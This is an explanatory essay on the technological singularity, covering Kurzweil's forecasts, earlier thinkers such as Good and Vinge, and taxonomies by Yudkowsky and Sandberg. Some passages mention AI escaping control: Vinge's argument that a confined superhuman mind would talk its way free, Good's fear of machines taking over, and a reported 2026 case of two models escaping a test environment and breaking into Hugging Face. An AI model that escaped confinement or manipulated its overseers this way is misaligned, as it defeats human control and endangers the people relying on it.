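# The technological singularity beyond Ray Kurzweil: what researchers claim, where they differ, and whether the field rests on a few advocates

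## What is the singularity hypothesis, and what did Kurzweil claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology starts to advance so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such a point lies ahead. Most proponents expect the acceleration to come from machines that help build better machines, but they differ on how that would work, how long it would take and what would become of humans. The public knows the idea mainly through Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author who puts the singularity in 2045 and expects people to merge with their computers.

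The word "singularity" became common among technology executives in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark all said that year that the singularity had begun. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors the same, but admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". These executives can hardly mean Kurzweil's event, which he still expects to be almost two decades away. Clark, for example, meant the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow, a definition he took from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

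Four narrower terms help distinguish the versions. Human-level AI can do the intellectual work that a capable human can do. Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. An intelligence explosion, a phrase that the statistician I. J. Good used in 1965, is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an intelligence explosion, though people often conflate the two. Progress can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, so showing that AI helps to build AI does not prove that an explosion will follow. Kurzweil's version adds a date and a merger with machines, which are not part of any of these definitions.

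### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The name comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) defines a singularity as a point where a function breaks down, usually because it has grown toward infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses the example of y = 1/x, where y passes every finite limit as x shrinks toward zero.

Hyperbolic growth increases without limit in a finite time because its doubling time shrinks fast enough. Exponential growth, which most people have in mind when they talk about runaway technology, does not, because its doubling time is constant. Suppose an exponential quantity and a hyperbolic one both start at 1. The first doubles every two years. The second takes two years to double, then one year to double again, then half a year, then a quarter.

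| Size | Year, with doublings of 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Year, with doublings of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The two curves look identical for the first two years. But the second curve's doubling times of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Its formula is 4/(4 − t), which has no value at t = 4. This point is the model's mathematical singularity. It is a property of the equation and doesn't imply that anything real becomes infinite. A real process could follow the curve for a while, but it would have to leave it before year 4.

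A quantity's doubling time can keep shrinking without the quantity ever reaching a mathematical singularity, where it would become infinite at a finite date. If successive doublings take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4 years (2 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. This growth is roughly "double exponential", meaning that the number of doublings itself grows exponentially, and it is much faster than ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil claims this kind of growth for computing.

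### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil started forecasting as an inventor. He says he concluded in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and began to model how fast the technologies around them were improving. During the 1990s he developed those models into what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary and technological change speeds up exponentially. He uses it throughout *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*, and set it out point by point in a 2001 essay.

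In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolutionary processes accelerate through feedback. Each stage uses methods produced by the previous one, so better methods arrive sooner. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. The output of the process, such as its speed or power per dollar, therefore grows exponentially. A second feedback raises the rate of exponential growth itself, because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation, so his charts run from the first cells to the personal computer on a single line.

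Kurzweil also responds to the objection that exponential trends run out. He argues that each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. When one paradigm levels off, another takes over, so the overall trend stays exponential. His main example is computing. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was by his count the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the sixth. He wrote that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

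The essay includes a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help people learn how to build better ones. Then W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now let spending on computation, N, grow exponentially too, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to N times V. The growth rate then rises along with spending, and the solution is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is actually a slower curve, whose exponent rises with the square of time. The formula that he fits to historical machines is a true double exponential.)

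That fitted formula puts calculations per second for $1,000 at 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). It gives about 10^−5 for 1900 and 10^9.4 for 2000. Extended to 2045, it gives about 10^24, with a doubling time of about eight months. The result is finite for every year, including 2045. Kurzweil writes that the growth rates "remain finite" and look like a rupture only to people whose minds have stayed as they are.

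Kurzweil claims that what he calls the paradigm-shift rate, the pace at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another, doubles every decade, more slowly than computing power. From this he derives his best-known calculation, that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and its first 25 years will contain 100. Both figures follow if the first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, the third as 80 and so on. He argues that people miss this acceleration because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the recent pace will continue. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view.

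Critics have disputed the charts behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns almost from the start, but the claim itself is definite. It differs from the idea of an intelligence explosion in that Kurzweil thinks the acceleration began billions of years ago, and that self-improving machines are the latest thing to continue it rather than cause it.

### 2029, 2045 and the merger

Kurzweil connects the growth of computing to human-level AI by estimating how much computing a brain does. He assumes 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He isn't very concerned about errors in the estimate because, if computing power doubles about once a year, an error by a factor of 100 moves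 the date by roughly six years.

Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone does not produce intelligence. He expects the software to come largely from the brain. Scanners are also improving exponentially, he argues, and researchers will use them to work out how each brain region operates and then copy the principles. In his 2005 book, he predicts effective software models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s and computers that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. (To pass, a machine must hold a typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's.) His date for human-level AI is 2029. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that in 1999 he had predicted both a passed Turing test and artificial general intelligence (AGI) by that year. By AGI he means a computer that can do anything a human can do. This is a far more demanding standard than the Turing test, so a forecaster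 could be right about one and wrong about the other.

The singularity follows sixteen years later. Kurzweil defines it as a period, not an instant, in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. During those years, machines with human-level abilities gain advantages that brains lack. They copy skills to one another in seconds, run on circuits far faster than neurons, and can read and rewrite their own designs. His account thus includes recursive self-improvement, a cycle he says unaided humans will be unable to follow. But he introduces it to answer the objection that the pace of change can't keep rising once it outruns human thought. He replies that it can, because the thinking will no longer be only human. He describes the machines as continuing the existing trend, with no sudden jump away from it.

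Kurzweil expects people to merge with the new intelligence by taking it into their bodies, mainly through nanobots, which are robots built at the molecular scale. These would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with its neurons. He argues that the biological part of a person's intelligence is effectively fixed, while the artificial part at least doubles in power every year. At that rate, an implant with one percent of the brain's thinking capacity would overtake the brain after seven years. Most human intelligence would eventually be nonbiological, but Kurzweil still considers it human: "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological." He expects people to live as long as they want, and he expects intelligence to eventually spread from Earth through the universe. He also concedes that the singularity will amplify humanity's destructive inclinations.

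Some writers hold that humans cannot see past the singularity, just as no observer can see past the event horizon of a black hole. Kurzweil finds looking beyond the singularity "difficult, although not impossible". The merger he predicts influences this view, because if future minds are enlarged versions of present ones, we have some basis for reasoning about them.

His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in June 2024 and kept both dates. According to the publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to it and become a million times more intelligent. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him promising a billionfold increase by the same year. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on his forecasts,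 describes the stages he expects. Digital copies of particular people, built from the messages and videos they leave behind, would arrive late in this decade, followed by brain–computer interfaces and nanobots in the 2030s and redesigned bodies in the 2040s and 2050s.

Kurzweil has not changed his position since. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco in 2026, he said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029, according to Cha Min-ju of the Korean daily Kukmin Ilbo. He granted that AI could cause harms such as unemployment but judged that the benefits would outweigh them. He also predicted that death from ageing would end in 2032, when he expects medical progress to give people back a full year for each year they live, up from his estimate of four months today. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him on the merger of humans and AI, which he describes as one more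 extension of the human mind: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." By then he was also advising Subsense, a brain–computer interface company.

### Why the public came to know the idea as his

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil credits the mathematician John von Neumann, Good, Vinge and several others for the idea of the singularity before presenting his own view. He brought the idea a wide audience. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was a bestseller, and the press profile *Kurzweil's law* (November 2001) credits it with reviving a "long-languishing debate" over machine intelligence. The profile says he spots the next new thing and then announces it "through a megaphone", and it calls *The Singularity Is Near* much anticipated, four years before publication. That book also became a bestseller.

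Kurzweil drew attention again with the sequel. PC Gamer covered his interview with the Guardian and noted his job title at Google, "principal researcher and AI visionary". He repeated the 2029 forecast on Joe Rogan's podcast. A review on the legal site JD Supra opened with Bill Gates's praise of him as the best person Gates knew at predicting the future of AI. His two fixed dates, 2029 and 2045, probably helped too, because a year is easier to put in a headline than a growth equation.

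For many readers, "the singularity" came to mean Kurzweil's version of it. PC Gamer defines it as the melding of human consciousness with AI, which Kurzweil added and which is not part of the general hypothesis. The Independent's *Google’s AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction* describes AI surpassing all humans and setting off an "intelligence explosion", which is Good's idea, but presents it under Kurzweil's name and with his date. A reader of either article could reasonably conclude that the singularity is one man's prophecy, to be accepted or rejected along with him. Whether that is right depends on who else developed the idea, how much their versions differ from his on mechanism and timing, and whether the field depends on a few well-known advocates.

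## Who developed the idea independently of Kurzweil?

Most of what readers associate with Kurzweil was in print before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" for a break in human history in 1958, I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in a magazine column in 1983. Kurzweil's first book on intelligent machines appeared in 1990, so none of the three can have taken the idea from his books. It is less clear how independent they were of one another.

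### Condorcet as a forerunner

The earliest candidate is Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and revolutionary. Prasad (2019) argues in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically.

Prasad's model starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose the members of a group vote on whether a statement is true, and each judges independently with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than the minority, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, one person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three people about 65%, and a majority of 101 people about 98%. Prasad adds a feedback loop that he finds in Condorcet's political writings. Better collective judgment leads to better teaching,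 which raises p, and to better technology and health, which raise the number of people. Both changes further improve collective judgment.

Condorcet wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* during the Terror. He argued in it that scientific progress improves education, which in turn advances science. He expected the average human lifespan to increase forever, and he thought education might improve the physical basis of the intellect. Two centuries later, Kurzweil made similar predictions about longevity and intelligence.

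The feedback Condorcet describes is much like Kurzweil's, but his jury theorem doesn't describe an explosion. A majority's chance of being right rises more slowly as it approaches 1 and can't exceed it, whereas a hyperbolic curve has no ceiling. The theorem is also about human voters, not machines. Prasad calls this an intelligence explosion because he uses the phrase for any hypothesis that accelerating knowledge and technology will radically change humanity. He doesn't claim that Good or Vinge learned anything from Condorcet. He thinks later scholars had to rediscover much of Condorcet's work because most of it had no English translation.

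### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

The word "singularity" comes from Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. It recalls a conversation between the two about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had. Both men would have known the term from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value.

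Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it but not around this sentence, and he didn't say which of them chose the word "singularity". In a letter accompanying a draft, Ulam said he had written the obituary "in haste" to meet a deadline. The sentence is therefore weak evidence for von Neumann's exact words, though it is good evidence that the two men discussed the idea.

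It also does not mention superhuman machines. Von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* discusses another consequence of acceleration. He argued that industry had been able to grow safely because it always had more territory to expand into, and that it was now running out of room on Earth.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. That machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good doesn't present the idea as new. He cites three earlier works for the explosion, and finds it curious that people so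 seldom make the point outside science fiction.

I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. In it, he responds to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure.

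Most of the paper is about how brains and machines might store memories and meanings, and very little is about the explosion. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a huge artificial neural network with many parts working at once. An instructor would teach it through positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

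Good also tried to estimate what the machine would be worth. He took an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and proposed a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or make humanity redundant.

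In 1965 Good was hopeful on balance, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. The New Statesman (2023) quotes an autobiographical note, written in the third person, in which Good suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good, who is most often credited with the idea of an intelligence explosion, thus came to expect nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil expects from it.

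### Moravec and Vinge

The roboticist Hans Moravec was writing about intelligent machines by 1977. According to Prasad, Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that Moore's law and similar trends would lead robots to surpass humans in reasoning and behaviour in about 50 years. Kurzweil later made the same kind of argument from hardware, using his estimate of the brain's computing power. Prasad says Kurzweil reached similar conclusions in 1990 from evidence outside robotics.

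According to Prasad, Vinge argued in a 1983 column in *Omni* that rapidly self-improving AI would soon approach a technological singularity beyond which nobody could predict events. He developed the argument in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium held that March. He predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He lists four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers become superhumanly intelligent, large networks "wake up" together with their users, interfaces join people closely to computers, or biologists improve the human brain.

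Vinge argued that progress would then speed up because minds can test ideas faster than nature can. Natural selection tests each adaptation in the real world, while humans can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans had left other animals.

In the paper, Vinge quotes both Ulam and Good, and disagrees with both. He thinks von Neumann had only "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge considers the creation of superhuman intellect central. He thinks Good understood the runaway but avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge takes his hardware trend from Moravec's 1988 book. He also argues with Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who believed that people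 could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replies that a mind thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. His 32 references do not include Kurzweil.

Vinge also wrote at length about what he called intelligence amplification, the enhancement of people through computers. He thought it was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He discussed direct links between brains and computers, and the best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but decided he couldn't promise that, because humans have evolved to compete in deadly ways and a newly built mind might be kinder.

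Moravec and Vinge evidently knew each other's work. Moravec's website has a copy of Vinge's essay, under the title *Technological Singularity*, among the material for his 1998 book *Robot*. That year Vinge described one of Moravec's scenarios, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while harsh competition prevails everywhere else, and said he hoped Moravec's forthcoming book would include it.

### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's concept

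By the late 1990s, people interested in the future often discussed the singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought their conversations wandered too much to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) says he invited 34 people to write comments, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

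Hanson invited Good and Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, several novelists, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two younger writers who later became prominent in the debate over AI risk. He did not invite Kurzweil. Thirteen people commented, but Good and Moravec did not.

Vinge noticed that most people he met doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. These commentators mostly accepted that it was possible, but disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson argued that humans, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly, so they should be able to understand a greater mind at least in general terms. Bostrom thought that unpredictability should not be part of the definition of the singularity.

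Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply. Intuitively, he still favoured the strong claim, but he was now ready to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively" different and harder to understand. He also described a superhuman that people could partly understand. Its conscious self might be no deeper than a human's, but vast unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He agreed with Peter McCluskey that the word "singularity" wrongly suggests that something becomes infinite.

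Yudkowsky, far more enthusiastic than the critics, wrote that the singularity was both good and unavoidable, and that his first allegiance was to it rather than to humanity. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

Vinge fared less well in the dispute about speed. The philosopher Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, since humans have not managed to raise their own intelligence much. He also expected any superintelligence to depend on slower people and institutions for money and cooperation, so its effects would spread gradually. Vinge responded that he might be wrong for a different reason. The effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power,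 so that each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount. Large systems would then keep failing, and machines might never reach human level. He suggested that if engineers began to get results from very powerful hardware with "non-deterministic, biological approaches" instead of conventional software engineering, the singularity was probably on its way. Today's neural networks, which developers train on data rather than program line by line, fit his description fairly well.

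In *Singularity*, a message to the email list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) wanted an argument for why change would come so fast. He pointed out that most thoughtful people would accept radical change over a billion years, while Vinge expected it within a few years of the first superhuman machines. The only support Hanson could find was Vinge's comparison with evolution, which he took to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He countered that progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had later become enormously faster without raising the rate of progress much.

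Nine days later, Hanson forwarded the list a message from Vinge that did not answer this argument. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence appeared plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and it would bring forms of progress that were harder to understand than past ones. He thought a very sudden transition was the most likely outcome, and the second most likely was no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

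Half an hour later Hanson (1998), in another *Singularity* message, gave up on a focused debate. He concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. That is a little harsh, because Vinge had offered the comparison with evolution, but the concept had clearly become weaker. In 1993 Vinge had called superhuman intelligence "the essence" of the singularity in one passage and the intellectual runaway "the essence" in another. His two points of 1998 kept only superhuman intelligence.

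### What Kurzweil took over and what he added

Kurzweil's main books came out after this debate. The table compares earlier statements of the main ideas with the form Kurzweil gave them.

| Idea | In print before 1999 | Kurzweil's version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge helps produce more knowledge, so progress accelerates | Condorcet, in the 1790s | One law for evolution and technology, with a fitted formula for computing |
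| A "singularity" in human history | Ulam, 1958; Vinge's column, 1983 | A period of rapid change, with the date 2045 |
| Machines that design better machines | Good, 1965 | A continuation of an older trend, not its cause |
| Hardware trends as a guide to when machines will match people | Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI in 2029 |
| People enhanced by close links to computers | Vinge, 1993 | Nanobots in the brain, and mostly nonbiological human intelligence |

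Vinge's paper had already described the merger with machines, the most recognisable part of Kurzweil's account, and Drexler had published his book on nanotechnology in 1986. Kurzweil mainly added a fixed timetable and the law of accelerating returns, which placed all of these ideas on one historical curve.

Prasad says that von Neumann, Good, the novelist Stanislaw Lem, Vinge, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil made "important, independent contributions". Good's work was clearly independent of Kurzweil's, because his paper appeared before Kurzweil had begun to study technological trends. The description is less true of the group as a whole. By 1993 Vinge was building on Ulam, Good and Moravec, and Kurzweil's 2005 book credits von Neumann, Good and Vinge, so their agreement by that time can't count as several separate discoveries. Kurzweil has also shaped how later readers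 learn about his predecessors. When Prasad describes the contributions of von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Moravec, he cites Kurzweil's 2005 book alongside each original source.

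## Do researchers mean the same event by the singularity?

Researchers use "the singularity" for different events. Good described a runaway process that would start with one kind of machine, Vinge a limit on what humans can foresee, and Kurzweil the steep part of a curve that began with the first cells. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group that supported his work. He complained that people kept mixing them into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one; the core claims support one another, but the stronger ones mostly conflict.

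### Yudkowsky's three schools

The first school is accelerating change, and its main advocate is Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, which is his objection to the "intuitive linear" view. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon. Its core claim is that humans have been the smartest minds on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and that technology will soon produce something smarter, which will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as that mind to know what it would do.

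The third school, the intelligence explosion, is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence leads to further improvements. In the strong version, each improvement sets off on average more than one other of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to a total of about ten, including the first, and the process would die out. Above 1, the process keeps growing as long as the average holds. In this version, progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

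Someone can believe all three core claims at once: change is speeding up, it will soon produce smarter minds, and those minds will speed it up further. The strong claims are harder to combine. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can make that prediction, because nobody can outguess smarter minds. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the forecast is also too slow, because the machines would make progress outpace Moore's law. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out, because anyone who says that the runaway will end in superintelligence is predicting what lies beyond the horizon.

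These conflicts only concern what happens after the first smarter-than-human mind. A smooth curve can still give a date for its arrival, and Vinge used the trend in computer hardware this way when he concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI is the same type of forecast. His 2045 date is different because, by his own account, machines will be rewriting their own designs by then. He can keep that date only if those machines stay on the curve that humans started, which means rejecting the strong claims of both other schools.

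### What would be unpredictable, and to whom?

The unpredictability thesis is Vinge's claim that humans cannot foresee events after greater-than-human intelligence exists. He came to it partly through science fiction. In 1993 he wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. Even then, galactic empires might have seemed to belong to a posthuman age, but by 1993 he thought interplanetary ones did too.

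Yudkowsky illustrates the thesis with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. You would have to play at its level to know where it would move. But a beginner who can't guess any of its moves can still predict that it will win. If observers know what a more intelligent machine is trying to do, they can predict the result much more easily than how the machine will achieve it.

Bostrom had made a related argument in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), which collects statements that he, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the novelist David Brin and others wrote for Hanson's debate. He distinguished very fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and argued that the first two could happen without the third. He thought a superintelligence would have great power to shape the world to its values, which it would get from its creators, so a forecaster needs to work out which values those creators are likely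 to have. Under what he called the "track hypothesis", each plausible value defines a track, and once the world is on one, it moves towards the state that value ranks highest.

He saw two gaps in this forecast. The creators might make a serious mistake and build in values they did not intend. Even someone who knew the right value might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy it, or to imagine what living in that world would be like. The first gap seems larger to me, because the forecast depends on the creators' ability to pass on their values.

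Bostrom also objected on practical grounds that if nothing about the world after the singularity could be known, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions. Vinge did not follow the strong thesis consistently. In his 1993 paper, he urged people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions, and he predicted that superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths and copy and merge parts of themselves. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would probably not add up to any human insight. By the same reasoning, a sped-up human mind would think human thoughts sooner, and only strong superhumanity would make the future unknowable.

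Physics would still apply after the singularity. Another contributor to the 1998 collection listed limits that would bind any machine, however intelligent. Signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light. Quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists noticed only in 1982, although the facts they needed dated from the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that neither classical nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. People can therefore identify limits on future machines without knowing how those machines will work. But we can't infer from these limits whether humans will still have jobs or be alive. The contributor conceded that such limits are "arguably not so interesting", and was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

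Bostrom expected that if many independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, but he suspected that there might not be many such agents.

Unpredictability also depends on who is predicting. One contributor preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, and thought most people had already reached that horizon, since they had no useful model of where civilisation was going. Another argued that humans can in principle follow any computation, so a greater mind would differ from ours only as a computer with more memory differs from one with less. Given enough time and data, a person could understand anything it thought. But an explanation that takes ten thousand years to read is useless to anyone who has to act on it. The unpredictability thesis is plausible if it means that unaided humans could not predict details in time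 to use them, but it fails if it means that nobody could know anything.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a finer classification in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), which lists nine meanings of the term and some of the people who have used them.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
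| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, along with the economy and social change | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Gary Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| D. Superintelligence | Technology creates a smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute, the former name of Yudkowsky's group |
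| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, such as posthumans succeeding humans | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
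| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and stops accelerating | Theodore Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

Sandberg finds three main groups in this list, much like Yudkowsky's schools, and credits Bostrom with noticing them first. He also distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy changes. Either could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history, so two people who both expect an intelligence explosion could disagree about whether it will take an afternoon or a century.

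Several of these events could happen without the others. Superintelligence, for example, does not require acceleration. Suppose humans stay at 100 on some scale of intelligence, while machines start at 20 and gain 5 points a year. The machines overtake humans after 16 years without speeding up. Sandberg notes that this could still look like a sudden leap, because people are less sensitive to differences far below human level than to differences near it.

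A prediction horizon can arise without superintelligence. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly adjust prices and quantities. Under some conditions the model is chaotic, so small errors about the present grow exponentially. If such errors doubled every year, a 1% error would exceed 100% within seven years, and measuring ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about three years.

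Meaning H defines the singularity as the moment when progress starts to slow, which is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. By that definition, it could already have passed. D. J. LePoire fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint in 1925. Yudkowsky dismisses this meaning because it comes with no argument for why the moment would be important.

The classification also affects what counts as evidence. Sandberg thinks historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because these need not come from a process that is already under way. Good could therefore be right or wrong about an intelligence explosion whether or not Kurzweil's charts are correct.

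### The declarations of 2026

On 25 July 2026, the podcast Relentless released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is the moment." In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026), he describes the present as the moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Days before the interview came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

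Altman's statement fits the core claim of accelerating change, but it would also have fit in 1926, because on that view change has been speeding up for thousands of years. It does not fit the strong event-horizon claim, since he also predicted that the result would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". It best matches the early part of an intelligence explosion. Zahn takes him to mean that the technology can now improve itself. Altman had titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", and Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

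AI had not yet met the conditions of the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (6 August 2026) reported that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would improve itself with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

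According to Axios, Musk had been saying much the same as Altman since January. In late July he wrote: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Being superhuman at many things falls short of superintelligence, which would mean surpassing humans in nearly every field. It also doesn't establish a feedback loop or a limit on prediction.

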